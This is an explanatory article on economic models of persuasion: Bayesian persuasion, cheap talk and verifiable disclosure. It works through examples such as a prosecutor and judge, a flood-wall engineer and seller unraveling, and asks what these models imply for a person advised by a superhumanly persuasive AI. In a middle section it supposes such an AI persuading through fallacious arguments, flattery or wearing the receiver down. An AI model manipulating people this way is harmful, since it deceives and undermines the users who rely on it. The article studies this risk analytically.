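# Game-theoretic models of persuasion and what they imply for a receiver facing a superhumanly persuasive AI

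## What does a game of persuasion consist of?

In economics, a game of persuasion is a mathematical model of two parties, one of whom influences what the other knows. The sender has information, or controls how it is revealed, and wants the receiver to act in a particular way. The receiver gets the sender's message and then chooses an action that affects them both. The sender and receiver could be a seller and a buyer, a lobbyist and a politician, or a school that gives grades and the employers who read them. Economists use these models to work out when a message from an interested party should change the receiver's mind, and who gains when it does. The same questions apply to a person who takes advice from an AI system that knows more than she does, argues better, and may have different goals.

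Much of this literature uses "persuasion" in a narrow sense. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) lists three ways of changing what somebody does: altering her incentives with a payment or a threat, making the action easier for her, and giving her information. It reserves the word "persuasion" for the third. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2010) also leaves out payments and coercion, but it includes the parts of a message that carry no information, such as an advertising jingle, which Kamenica's definition would exclude.

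### The prosecutor and the judge

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduced a courtroom example that later authors often reuse. The prosecutor is the sender, and the judge is the receiver, who can convict or acquit the defendant. The defendant is either guilty or innocent, and the judge doesn't know which. Game theorists call this unknown fact the state, and it determines which action is best for the receiver.

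A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player. The judge gets 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. So they want the same verdict when he is guilty and opposite verdicts when he is innocent. Before seeing any evidence, both put the probability of guilt at 30%, which is called the prior. The probability the judge holds after a message is her posterior.

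If the judge thinks the defendant is guilty with probability $p$, convicting has an expected payoff of $p$ and acquitting has an expected payoff of $1-p$, so she convicts once $p$ reaches one half. At exactly one half she is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume she then does what the prosecutor prefers. The threshold is one half because she minds both kinds of error equally. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2019) allows one error to be worse than the other. Convicting an innocent person reduces the judge's payoff by $q$, acquitting a guilty one reduces it by $1-q$, and she convicts when her posterior exceeds $q$. In the original example $q$ is 0.5, while for a judge who thinks a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, it is 0.9.

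With only her 30% prior of guilt, the judge acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time. Her prior-only payoff, the expected payoff if she ignores the sender, is therefore 0.7, and listening benefits her only if it raises her expected payoff above that. The prosecutor gets nothing when she acquits everyone, so he can only gain by communicating.

### Bayes' rule, and why beliefs cannot drift one way

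Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Suppose a forensic test reports a match for 80% of guilty defendants and, by mistake, for 10% of innocent ones (invented figures, and not the test a clever prosecutor would choose). Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 24 of those match. The other 70 are innocent and 7 of those match. The judge therefore sees 31 matches, and 24 of them belong to guilty people:

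$$P(\text{guilty}\mid\text{match})=\frac{0.8\times 0.3}{0.8\times 0.3+0.1\times 0.7}=\frac{0.24}{0.31}\approx 0.77$$

After a match, she puts the probability of guilt at 77% and convicts. Of the 69 people who don't match, 6 are guilty, so after a non-match her estimate falls to about 9% and she acquits.

Now average the two posteriors, weighting each by how often it occurs. She ends up at 77.4% in 31 cases out of 100 and at 8.7% in the other 69, and $0.31\times 0.774+0.69\times 0.087$ comes to 0.30, which is where she started. It always will. The test sorts the same 30 guilty people into two piles, 24 in one and 6 in the other, and no way of sorting them makes more of them. In symbols, for any set of messages $m$,

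$$\sum_m P(m)\,P(\text{guilty}\mid m)=P(\text{guilty}).$$

So no sender can move a correct Bayesian in one direction on average. If a match raises the judge's belief, the lack of a match has to lower it. An exhibit that would look equally damning whether the defendant was guilty or innocent doesn't change her belief. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a spread of posteriors that averages to the prior "Bayes plausible". They also prove the converse, that for every such spread there is some test or reporting rule that produces it, so Bayes' rule constrains only the average.

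The receiver's average action can change even when her average belief does not. Without the test the judge convicts nobody, and with it she convicts 31 defendants in 100. The prosecutor benefits because his payoff is lopsided. A rise in her belief in guilt past 50% wins him a conviction, while a fall from 30% to 9% does him no harm, because she was going to acquit anyway. The judge also benefits in this example, since her verdicts are now right in 87 cases out of 100 instead of 70.

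If the judge's prior is incorrect, an honest test can shift her average belief. Suppose 60 of every 100 defendants are guilty but she assumes 30 are. The same honest test will then raise her average belief from 30% to about 44%, which is closer to the truth. A sender can also shift her average belief by misleading her about the test's error rates. This can push her steadily in one direction for as long as she is mistaken about them, without making her belief more accurate.

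### Strategy and equilibrium

The judge could look up the laboratory's error rates. A prosecutor's habits are harder to know because he chooses them with her reaction in mind, and she has to work out how he behaves before she can infer anything from what he tells her.

A strategy is a complete plan of action. The sender's strategy specifies what he communicates in each state, possibly at random, and the receiver's specifies which action she takes after each message. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other, where the receiver derives her beliefs from the sender's strategy by Bayes' rule.

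Suppose a prosecutor knows the truth and can say "guilty" or "innocent" as he likes. If the judge believed whatever he said, his best reply would be to say "guilty" every time. He would then be right in only 30% of cases, so believing him would no longer be her best reply, and this pair of strategies is not an equilibrium. If he says "guilty" every time and she acquits regardless of what he says, neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, in which his statements give her no information.

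The definition assumes that the receiver knows the prosecutor's strategy, including when he lies, even if she knows nothing about the defendant beyond her prior. Many games of communication also have more than one equilibrium, and Bayes' rule gives no answer for a message that the sender never sends, because it divides zero by zero. Theorists deal with these problems by adding assumptions. Fréchette and his coauthors, for example, assume that a sender with a good case tells the truth whenever doing so doesn't make him worse off, which leaves only one possible outcome in their game.

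### What a message can be

The three main models share this structure but differ in what the sender can send. Sobel (2007), in *Cheap Talk*, writes $M(t)$ for the set of messages available to a sender who has observed the state $t$. If the set is the same in every state, the sender can send any of these messages whatever he has observed. His messages are then cheap talk, which means that sending them doesn't directly change his payoff, they bind no one, and the receiver can't check them. If the set contains only the true report, he must send it. Models of verifiable evidence cover both of these cases and those in between, where the messages he can send depend on the state.

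*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the classic model of claims the receiver cannot verify. A better-informed sender makes a claim, and the receiver then takes an action that determines how well both of them do. In the courtroom, the sender is a prosecutor who knows the truth and asserts something.

In the second model, verifiable disclosure, the sender has a DNA report that he can file or withhold but can't forge. Kamenica and Gentzkow trace this model to two 1981 papers, by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, and say the sender has to tell the truth, though not necessarily the whole truth.

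In Bayesian persuasion, the third model, the sender chooses earlier. The prosecutor decides what investigation to run (which tests, which witnesses, which questions to the expert) before he sees the result, and the law obliges him to report the result in full. His choice amounts to a signaling scheme, a rule giving the probability of each message in each state, and the judge knows which scheme he chose. Commitment is the ability to fix a rule in advance, where the other player can see it, and then keep to it. The prosecutor's choice determines what both of them can learn, and he doesn't need to know anything the judge doesn't when he makes it.

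Real prosecutors differ from this one, and Kamenica addresses the obvious objections. A real prosecutor can order another test if he dislikes the first result, but a plan to run a second test if the first fails is itself a scheme, so he could have chosen it at the outset. He also can't discover the whole truth, but we can redefine the state as the result of the best investigation he could run, without changing the mathematics. To support the assumption that he reports everything, Kamenica and Gentzkow cite *Brady v. Maryland*, in which the US Supreme Court ruled that a prosecutor violates due process by failing to disclose material evidence favorable to the accused. He would share evidence unfavorable to the accused anyway.

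Fréchette and colleagues fit all three models into a single game. The sender announces a reporting rule, then learns the state and may privately revise the rule. With probability $\rho$ the message comes from the rule he announced, and otherwise from the revised one. If $\rho$ is zero, the announcement does not bind him, and the game is cheap talk if he can misreport the state or disclosure if he can only conceal it. If $\rho$ is one and he can choose any rule, the game is Bayesian persuasion. So a receiver has two things to ask about a sender, whether he can fake the content of a message and whether he can secretly change the rule that produced it. A chatbot's bare assertion is cheap talk, while a document that the user can check for herself is closer to the DNA report.

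### Where the eloquence went

In the basic models, a sender persuades only through what his message reveals about the state, so the prosecutor's speaking skill has no effect of its own. Suppose he closes with an eloquent speech. If he would have given the same speech against an innocent defendant, it is equally likely in both states, so Bayes' rule leaves the judge at her prior and she acquits. If good speeches are harder to write against an innocent defendant, the speech is evidence of guilt, and she should update by exactly as much as that difference in difficulty warrants.

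The receiver also sees at once everything that follows from what she knows, so an argument built on facts she already has can't tell her anything new. Human judges can miss these implications. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, point out that economists have typically studied the disclosure of information and not its interpretation. In one of their examples, an estate agent tells buyers that house prices in the neighborhood are high because of the schools. The buyers may already know the prices, and the agent adds an interpretation of them.

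### What "superhumanly persuasive" could mean

The phrase "superhumanly persuasive" covers at least five different advantages, which affect different parts of the game.

The simplest advantage a sender can have is knowing more about the state. More detailed knowledge gives a sender who can commit to a disclosure scheme more schemes to choose from. But it may help very little if the sender can only make claims, because the receiver still needs a reason to believe him.

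Searching more evidence gives the persuader a different advantage. Two assistants working for a week will find a handful of usable documents, while a machine that reads every email the defendant ever wrote will find some genuine ones that look bad whether or not he is guilty. The judge can allow for this if she knows how wide the search was, because an innocent person's emails would also include a few that look bad. If she assumes that two assistants did the search, she will convict too readily.

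A sender might also predict the receiver better. A prosecutor who doesn't know whether the judge convicts at a 50% or a 70% probability of guilt must either build a stronger case than he may need or risk an acquittal. If he knows her threshold and her prior, he can build a case just strong enough to convict. The advantage grows when a sender faces many receivers and can speak to each alone. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model, a persuader does better with tailored, private messages than with one public message.

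The averaging rule still holds if the judge has the right prior and knows the sender's rule of conduct, including how widely he searches and how well he knows her. However much the sender knows, he can't raise her average belief. His knowledge only helps him choose more cleverly how her possible beliefs are spread around that average.

Better interpretations and arguments instead change how the receiver gets from evidence to belief. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's online appendix splits a persuader's effect on a receiver into the value to her of moving from her default reading of the data to the true one, and the effect of then moving from the true reading to the one the persuader proposes. Economists have typically emphasized the first part. A valid proof that she could never have found herself would change her mind and do her good, but a fallacious one whose flaw she can't find would change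 her mind just as effectively. Galperti (2019), in *Persuasion*, makes the related point that people are often reluctant to give up their worldviews, and that the standard Bayesian framework can't capture what it takes to change them.

Finally, a sender might influence the receiver without changing her beliefs. He could flatter her, wear her down, or make her fond of him, so that she does what he wants without thinking it any likelier that the defendant is guilty. DellaVigna and Gentzkow cover part of this by including preference-based models of persuasion alongside belief-based ones. In a thread titled *Bayesian persuasion* on LessWrong, a web forum where much discussion of AI risk takes place, an economist new to AI alignment asked whether Kamenica and Gentzkow's model could help people learn from a persuasive AI. One reply raised this difficulty, saying that in the real world the AI's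 moves might cause the judge to do something other than Bayesian updating. Another said that the model assumes the expert must tell the truth, when getting an AI to be truthful is the larger problem.

An outside observer can't easily tell which of the five a given system has. An experiment that only counts how many people changed their answers after talking to a machine could give the same number for a system with better facts as for one with better flattery.

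## How much can a sender tell with words alone?

A sender who has only words can say anything, whatever the truth is, so a receiver learns from him only if he has a reason to say different things when different things are true. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in an article also titled *Cheap Talk*, give the example of an employer, Rayco, that can assign a new employee, Sally, a demanding job or an undemanding one. Sally knows her ability and Rayco doesn't. If able people get bored in the undemanding job and less able people can't cope with the demanding one, Sally wants Rayco to know her ability and can simply tell it. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim to be able in either case, so Rayco learns nothing from her claim.

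### Babbling

Every game of cheap talk has a babbling equilibrium like the one in the courtroom. If the receiver ignores the sender's words, the sender gains nothing by choosing them carefully, and if the words are unrelated to the state, the receiver can do no better than ignore them. This equilibrium exists even when both sides would gain from communicating, as Sally and Rayco would if Sally wanted only the job that suited her.

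In the courtroom example, the judge acquits in every equilibrium, just as she does under babbling. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, so he uses only the statements most likely to get one. All the statements he uses must therefore lead to conviction with the same probability. The judge's posteriors after those statements average to her 30% prior, so after at least one of them she puts the probability of guilt at 30% or less and acquits for certain. The probability of conviction must then be zero after all of them. She may still learn a little (her posterior could be 20% after one statement and 40% after another), but she acquits either way, and her payoff stays at 0.7.

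This proof does not depend on how much the prosecutor knows, so a prosecutor with perfect knowledge of every case would do no better. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, a set of MIT lecture notes on cheap talk, adds that talk also achieves nothing in zero-sum games, where whatever one player gains the other loses.

### When the two sides partly agree

Most advisers want nearly what the receiver wants. Crawford and Sobel worked out how much such an adviser can say. Suppose an engineer advises a town on how high to build a flood wall. Heights range from 0 to 1, and the state $\theta$ is the best height for the town. The engineer knows $\theta$, while the town thinks every value is equally likely. If the town builds to height $a$, its loss is $(a-\theta)^2$ and the engineer's is $(a-\theta-b)^2$. The engineer's bias, $b$, is how much higher than $\theta$ he wants the wall to be, and both he and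 the town know it.

The town can't take his figure at face value, because he would add $b$ to it. Discounting the figure by $c$ doesn't help either, because, as Farrell and Rabin point out, the sender will then inflate it by $b+c$. The engineer can still communicate if his message is less precise. Suppose the town only ever draws one of a few conclusions, such as "low", "medium" or "high". Then he can only exaggerate by a lot, which could get him a wall far higher than even he wants.

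Suppose, then, that he reports only which of $N$ intervals contains $\theta$. The town builds to the midpoint of that interval, which is the average of the heights still possible. He will report honestly only if he is indifferent between two neighboring reports when $\theta$ lies on the boundary between them. If he preferred the upper report there, he would also lie and make it when $\theta$ was slightly below the boundary.

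Call the length of the lower interval $L$ and that of the upper one $L'$. Measured from the boundary, the two walls he can get are $L/2$ below it and $L'/2$ above it, and the wall he wants is $b$ above it. He is indifferent when both are equally far from what he wants:

$$\frac{L}{2}+b=\frac{L'}{2}-b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad L'=L+4b.$$

Each interval is $4b$ longer than the one below it. So an engineer who likes high walls can be fairly precise when he recommends a low one, but has to be vague when he recommends a high one.

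If the lowest interval has length $\ell$, the $N$ lengths add up to $N\ell+2bN(N-1)$. They have to fill the whole range from 0 to 1, so

$$\ell=\frac{1-2bN(N-1)}{N}.$$

Since $\ell$ must be positive, $N$ intervals are possible only if $2bN(N-1)<1$. Two intervals therefore require $b<1/4$. If the bias is 1/4 or more, only babbling is possible, even though the engineer still wants a higher wall whenever the town needs one.

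With $b=0.04$ there can be at most four intervals, with lengths 0.01, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.49 and boundaries at 0.01, 0.18 and 0.51. At $\theta=0.18$, the engineer wants a wall of 0.22. The reports for the intervals on either side lead to walls of 0.095 and 0.345, each 0.125 away from the one he wants. With $b=0.12$ only two intervals fit, with lengths 0.26 and 0.74.

Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium of their model has this interval form. Part of the reason is that any two walls the engineer can bring about must be at least $2b$ apart, so only a limited number fit on the scale. In a corrigendum to the 1982 article, Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected incorrect statements in the proof that these equilibria exist, but the theorem itself was right.

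The town's loss follows from the lengths. Within an interval of length $L$ its expected squared error is $L^2/12$, and $\theta$ falls in that interval with probability $L$, so the total is the sum of $L^3/12$ over all the intervals. For lengths that grow by $4b$ this comes to

$$\frac{1}{12N^2}+\frac{b^2(N^2-1)}{3}.$$

The left term is what the town would lose with $N$ equal intervals. The right term is the extra loss from making the intervals unequal, which is needed to keep the engineer honest.

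| Bias $b$ | Intervals | Lengths | Town's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| any | 1 (babbling) | 1 | 0.0833 |
| 0.04 | 2 | 0.42, 0.58 | 0.0224 |
| 0.04 | 3 | 0.173, 0.333, 0.493 | 0.0135 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.17, 0.33, 0.49 | 0.0132 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26, 0.74 | 0.0352 |

At a bias of 0.04, talk can remove 84% of the loss the town would suffer if it ignored the engineer. At 0.12, it can remove 58%. Most of the gain comes from the first division into two intervals, and the fourth interval adds almost nothing.

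As Wolitzky notes, both sides prefer the equilibria in which the town learns more. On average the town builds the wall to the right height, and the engineer wants it higher by $b$, so his expected loss is always the town's loss plus $b^2$. At $b=0.04$ his loss in the best equilibrium is 0.0148. If he could bind himself to report $\theta$ exactly, his loss would be 0.0016 and the town's would be zero. But once he has seen $\theta$ he will want to inflate it, and the town knows this. In this model, the town also can't bind itself to a rule for responding to his reports or to letting him decide.

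The engineer already knows $\theta$ exactly, so better instruments would not let him say more. The number of intervals depends only on $b$. An AI adviser with the same bias would face the same limit if both sides played the equilibrium. However, *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) found that the language models tested in this game revealed more than this limit allows.

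### When the sender wants the same thing in every state

The engineer's preferences depend on the state, but the prosecutor wants a conviction in every state, and a shop assistant on commission wants a sale whatever the goods are like. Senders like these two can still tell the receiver something useful if they have more than one way to get what they want.

Suppose a shop sells two products, A and B. One is good and the other bad, and the buyer thinks each is equally likely to be the good one. Buying the good one is worth +1 to her, buying the bad one −2, and buying nothing 0. With no further information, buying either product has an expected payoff of −0.5, so she buys nothing. She will buy a product only if she is at least two-thirds sure it is good.

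If the assistant earns the same commission on both, he can say "A is the good one" and she can believe him. He would earn no more by lying, so telling the truth is a best reply for him, and following his advice is a best reply for her. She gets +1 instead of 0, and he makes a sale every time instead of never. The prosecutor is in a worse position because he benefits from only one verdict.

Now let the commission be 1 on A and 2 on B. If the buyer followed every recommendation, he would recommend B even when A was the good one, so honest advice is no longer an equilibrium. Some communication survives, however. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, show that a sender with a fixed motive gains credibility by making his self-serving message less informative. Their example is a think tank that advises a lawmaker on two reforms, and the same construction works in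 the shop:

- When B is good, the assistant always recommends B. When A is good, he recommends A half the time and B half the time.
- After "A", the buyer is certain that A is good, and buys it.
- After "B", her probability that B is good is $0.5/(0.5+0.25)=2/3$. She is then indifferent between buying B and walking out, and she buys it half the time.

The assistant earns 1 by recommending A and half of 2, also 1, by recommending B. He is indifferent again, so this is an equilibrium. The buyer gains only when he recommends A, which happens a quarter of the time, so her expected payoff falls from 1 to 0.25. The assistant also loses, because he would have averaged 1.5 if he had advised her honestly and she had followed his advice.

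The size of the gap between the commissions doesn't matter to the buyer. If B paid 1.01 instead of 2, she would buy it more often on the assistant's recommendation, but he would still have to blur that recommendation until she was exactly indifferent, and 0.25 would still be the most she could expect. Concern for his future could make the assistant honest again. If each bad sale cost him at least the difference between the two commissions, in refunds or lost business, he would have no reason to recommend B when A was the good one.

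Lipnowski and Ravid give a general test for whether a sender can get a payoff higher than he would by giving no information. He can get it in equilibrium if and only if some way of informing the receiver, fully or partly, would bring him at least that much after every message he might send. In the shop, an honest assistant's worst message is "A", which brings him 1, so he can achieve 1. For the prosecutor, any way of informing the judge includes a message after which she acquits, so he gains nothing. Lipnowski and Ravid find the same for a think tank with a single reform to promote.

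*Persuasion by Cheap Talk* (Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2010) shows how much a sender can convey through comparisons. In one example, a seller offers two products whose qualities are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the buyer's alternative to buying is worth a random amount in the same range. If the seller says nothing, the buyer expects a quality of 1/2 from either product and buys with probability 1/2. If he tells her which one is better, she expects 2/3 from that one and buys with probability 2/3. She can believe him because praising one product implicitly disparages the other.

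Comparisons like this can be credible even when the sender cares more about one issue than the other. Chakraborty and Harbaugh imagine a news network with private information about two political scandals. It wants viewers to think both are serious, but it cares four times as much about the first. If it only reported which scandal was worse, it would always name the first. Viewers can correct for this by adjusting their estimates more when the network plays up the second. Each possible pair of seriousness levels is a point in a square, and the network reports which side of a line through the center the true point is on. If the line is rotated half a turn, the two reports swap places, so the one that was worth more to the network is now worth less. The difference in their value changes smoothly as the line turns, so it must be zero at some angle, where the network has no reason to lie. In the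 resulting equilibrium, playing up the first scandal raises viewers' estimate of it only slightly, while playing up the second raises their estimate of that one substantially.

The shop assistant can't adjust his meaning in this way because his information is a single fact with two possible values. He can only make one of his recommendations less reliable. An expert who knows about many issues can convey much more. Chakraborty and Harbaugh prove that when the expert's payoff is a weighted sum of the receiver's estimates, cheap talk can reveal almost everything except that weighted sum. A buyer could learn in detail how a range of products compare, but could learn nothing from the seller's words about whether the range as a whole was any good.

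Wolitzky doubts that these equilibria are robust. The assistant with equal commissions is indifferent between his two recommendations, so a slight private preference, such as wanting to clear his stock of A, would decide what he says, and the buyer would learn about that preference instead of the products. Chakraborty and Harbaugh reply in part that communication can survive if the sender's preferences only occasionally differ from what the receiver expects. But the receiver still has to know the sender's usual preferences. To interpret the news network correctly, for example, viewers need to know that it cares four times as much about one scandal as about the other.

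### Longer conversations

In the models so far, the sender speaks once and the receiver only listens. *Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) proves that a long conversation can achieve more than a single message. Surprisingly, this is true even when only the sender knows anything about the state and the receiver has no information to contribute.

The receiver can contribute randomness. She and the sender can toss a coin by talking. They each say "odd" or "even" at the same moment, and count it as heads if the words match and tails if they don't. As long as one of them picks at random, heads and tails are equally likely whatever the other says, so neither can rig the toss. Game theorists call this a jointly controlled lottery. The sender couldn't run it alone, because he would announce whichever result suited him.

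The engineer could make a partial report and then let such a lottery determine whether he says more or the town goes ahead and builds. He doesn't know which will follow when he reports, so he is choosing between gambles over which wall gets built, and his quadratic losses make him averse to risk. The risk attached to a report can deter him from exaggerating when he otherwise would. In the uniform example, three rounds of talk can leave both sides better off than the equilibria with a single message.

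Forges (2019), in *Games with incomplete information*, traces the mathematics to reports that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler prepared in the 1960s for the US disarmament agency. They were studying how a country reveals its secrets by acting on them. Actions early in a long repeated game work just like words if they have a negligible effect on the total payoff, and Forges explains how results about such games carry over to long conversations. She also shows that a neutral mediator, who hears the sender's report and passes on only part of it, can achieve in one step what a long conversation can.

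An unreliable channel can help too. In *Noisy Talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) suppose that messages sometimes don't arrive as sent. For the uniform example, they find that a small enough amount of noise can raise welfare at almost every level of bias, and that with the right level of noise the players can do as well as with any communication device.

### Which equilibrium will they play?

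With a bias of 0.04, the engineer and the town have four possible outcomes from a single message, and longer conversations add others. Babbling is always one of them. The definition of equilibrium gives no basis for choosing among them.

Farrell and Rabin think babbling is absurd when the two sides share a language and have no reason to deceive each other. It would require Rayco to treat "my ability is high" as noise, even when Sally wants the job that suits her. They think people start from the usual meaning of the words, then consider why the speaker would want them to believe it. On this view, a receiver may disbelieve a message but will still understand it.

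The opposite assumption, that people will share as much information as their incentives allow, has some support in the flood wall example. Crawford and Sobel show that, under certain conditions, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals before the sender learns the state. Wolitzky describes a more formal argument by Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), which considers what the engineer would do if $\theta$ were 0 and he wanted a wall of 0.04. If the two were babbling, the town would build to 0.5, and he would much rather admit that $\theta$ was 0 and get no wall. The town would have good reason to believe him, since he likes high walls. With three intervals he would get a wall of 0.087 and would still slightly prefer to admit the truth. With four he would get 0.005, which is closer to 0.04 than 0 is, so he would rather keep to his report. In the uniform example, only the equilibrium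 with the most intervals gives him no reason to admit that $\theta$ is 0.

The argument needs extra assumptions, though. It is enough to assume that higher states lead to higher messages and higher messages to higher actions, and that there is either a small cost of lying or a small chance that the sender is simply honest and the receiver simply believes him. Wolitzky says it isn't clear whether weaker assumptions would be enough.

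Farrell and Rabin reject the general rule that people will share as much as incentives allow. In their counterexample, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. Rayco gets 5 if it hires her for the right task, −2 if it hires her for the wrong one, and 3 if it hires her as a well-paid manager who chooses the task herself. Sally most wants to be the manager, but she would rather be hired for the right task than the wrong one. In one equilibrium, she reveals the right task before Rayco hires her, so Rayco gets its highest payoff. But this equilibrium requires Rayco to interpret anything she says, even "I won't tell you", as naming one of the tasks. In practice, she would keep quiet, Rayco would understand why, and it would hire her as the manager.

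The same difficulty affects some of Chakraborty and Harbaugh's equilibria. A seller auctioning one object can credibly tell bidders which of its two attributes is stronger. In their uniform example, this raises the expected price from 1/2 to 8/15 with four bidders but lowers it to 4/9 with two, because the information widens the gap between the two bidders' valuations and so weakens competition. With two bidders the seller would do better to reveal nothing, but the equilibrium still exists because bidders would also draw conclusions from silence. Wolitzky remarks that the usual refinements, the extra conditions theorists use to discard implausible equilibria, don't eliminate it.

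Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025) study a repeated game in which an adviser and a decision-maker with conflicting interests talk about a new decision each round. Some equilibrium gives the decision-maker her best possible payoff. But no payoffs close to that one survive renegotiation, because at some point both players would gain by agreeing on a different plan. The efficient equilibria that do survive are compromises. In one kind, the adviser tells the truth and the decision-maker doesn't use all of it to her own advantage.

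## If a sender cannot lie but can stay silent, does silence give it away?

The prosecutor could not win convictions with words alone, but in verifiable disclosure he also has evidence, which he can withhold but not forge. Under certain conditions, the receiver then learns everything he knows, because she has good reason to treat his silence as a sign that the evidence hurts his case.

### How silence becomes bad news

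Suppose a seller's product has a quality of 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and the buyer thinks each is equally likely. The seller knows the quality and can prove it at no cost. The buyer pays a price equal to the quality she expects.

If sellers never proved anything, the buyer would pay 3 for every product. But a seller whose product is worth 5 could get 5 by proving it, and a seller with a 4 could get 4, so both would do so. A silent seller must then have a 1, a 2 or a 3, and the buyer will pay him only 2. The seller with a 3 then gains by proving it, which leaves only 1 and 2, so the price for a silent seller falls to 1.5. The seller with a 2 then proves his quality as well. Only a seller with a 1 stays silent, and the buyer pays him 1. Economists call this chain of inferences unraveling.

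Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, stresses that the buyer can go through these steps without any experience of how sellers behave, because she can work out which sellers would profit from saying nothing. He deliberately chose a setting that favors deception, in which a monopolist sells to people who have never dealt with him and never will again.

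Vague statements don't help the seller either. In Grossman's example, a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and the seller labels it "at least six". The buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. Grossman asked whether the law should force sellers to disclose what they know. In this model, such a law would add nothing to a law against lying.

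In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proves the result without going step by step. His salesman can make any true report, however vague, and sells more when the buyer's estimate of quality is higher. He can always show her all his data, so he never makes a report that leaves her with a lower estimate than the full data would. Her estimates are therefore never too low, and because she is Bayesian they are right on average, so they can't be too high either. Whatever he reports, she ends up with the estimate she would have formed from the full data.

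Milgrom rules out babbling, in which the buyer ignores every report, by requiring her to act in her own interest after every report she might receive. A buyer holding proof of high quality wouldn't ignore it. The same requirement doesn't eliminate babbling in cheap talk, because there she never holds proof.

### The prosecutor with proof

The judge in the earlier example starts at a 30% probability of guilt and convicts at 50%. Suppose the prosecutor knows the truth and can either prove it or stay silent. He files the proof if the defendant is guilty and stays silent if the defendant is innocent, so the judge convicts when she sees proof and acquits when she doesn't. She is always right, which raises her payoff from 0.7 to 1. The prosecutor also gains, winning a conviction in 30% of cases, because his inability to lie makes him credible.

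If the prior probability of guilt is instead 60%, the judge convicts when she has no evidence, so the prosecutor doesn't need to prove anything. In one equilibrium he is always silent, she learns nothing, and she convicts everyone. Milgrom's argument doesn't exclude this, because it applies only to a sender who gains from every rise in the receiver's estimate, and the prosecutor gains nothing from raising the judge's belief from 60% to 100%. If, as Fréchette and colleagues assume, a sender with a good case reveals it whenever doing so doesn't hurt him, this equilibrium is no longer possible. The prosecutor then proves guilt whenever he can, so silence means innocence, and the judge is again always right.

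### What the argument assumes

Unraveling depends on several conditions besides the ban on lying:

- The receiver knows that the sender has the evidence.
- Proving something costs nothing, and neither does checking the proof.
- The receiver knows what the sender wants her to believe.
- The receiver is skeptical, meaning that she assumes the worst about whatever the sender leaves out.

Milgrom points out that the first of these is strong. It in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." A DNA report can prove that a sample matches, but no document can easily prove that there are no other documents.

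If the receiver doesn't know what the sender wants, she doesn't know what the worst case is. Suppose an appraiser knows the product's quality and is equally likely to be working for someone who wants a high price or someone who wants a low one, and the buyer can't tell which. An appraiser who wants a high price hides a 1 or a 2, and one who wants a low price hides a 4 or a 5. When the appraiser is silent, the average quality is therefore 3, which is what the buyer expected at the start, so neither appraiser has any reason to say more. The appraiser hides the quality in at least 40% of cases, and the buyer can't correct for it.

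The unraveling also stops if the receiver infers nothing from silence. If the buyer keeps paying 3 to silent sellers, those with a 1 or a 2 will stay silent and she will overpay. A later section covers experiments on whether real people and language models are skeptical enough.

### When proof is costly

Verrecchia (1983) studied a manager who must pay to disclose what he knows about his firm's value. According to Zhu's lecture slides *Verrecchia (1983)*, the manager discloses only news above a threshold, which exists because disclosure is costly.

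A version of the seller's problem shows how. Let quality be any number between 1 and 5, with all values equally likely, and let proof cost the seller $c$. If sellers with a quality below $t$ stay silent, the buyer pays a silent seller the average of 1 and $t$. A seller whose quality is exactly $t$ must be indifferent between paying for proof and staying silent:

$$t-c=\frac{1+t}{2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad t=1+2c.$$

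If proof costs 0.5, sellers whose products are worth less than 2 stay silent, and the buyer pays them 1.5. If it costs 2 or more, no seller proves anything. Either way, the buyer pays what silent sellers' products are worth on average, but she can't tell a product worth 1.1 from one worth 1.9. Silence no longer implies that the product is the worst possible one.

A higher cost of disclosure raises the threshold for disclosing, while Verrecchia's later work found that more precise information lowers it. Richardson (2001) explains in *Discretionary Disclosure* that this is because withholding precise information hurts a firm more. Sending a document now costs almost nothing, but disclosure can still be expensive if it gives competitors useful information.

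Proof may also be hard for the receiver to check. Grossman imagines a doctor who wants to explain his contribution to ulcer research to a patient, who might need four years of medical training to understand it. The doctor could quickly say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", but the patient couldn't verify it. An AI that knows far more than its user would often be in the doctor's position. If it didn't prove something, the user couldn't infer much from that, because it might have no proof that she could follow.

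Grossman's remedy is for the sender to guarantee a result the receiver can observe later. Suppose a car is worth $b_1$ to the buyer if it runs and $b_2$ if it breaks down. A full warranty pays her $b_1-b_2$ after a breakdown, so she doesn't need to know how likely one is. If the seller, a monopolist, offers a smaller warranty at a lower price, she refuses. He could have sold her the car with a full warranty at the highest price she would pay, which would have left her as well off as not buying, so he must expect to earn more from the smaller warranty. Grossman shows that any extra profit would come at her expense. This argument assumes that she dislikes risk and can't affect the chance of a breakdown.

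### When the sender may have nothing to show

A silent sender may be hiding something, or he may have no evidence. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings. He answered that investors can't be sure the manager knows anything, so a manager who withholds bad news can look like one who has no news.

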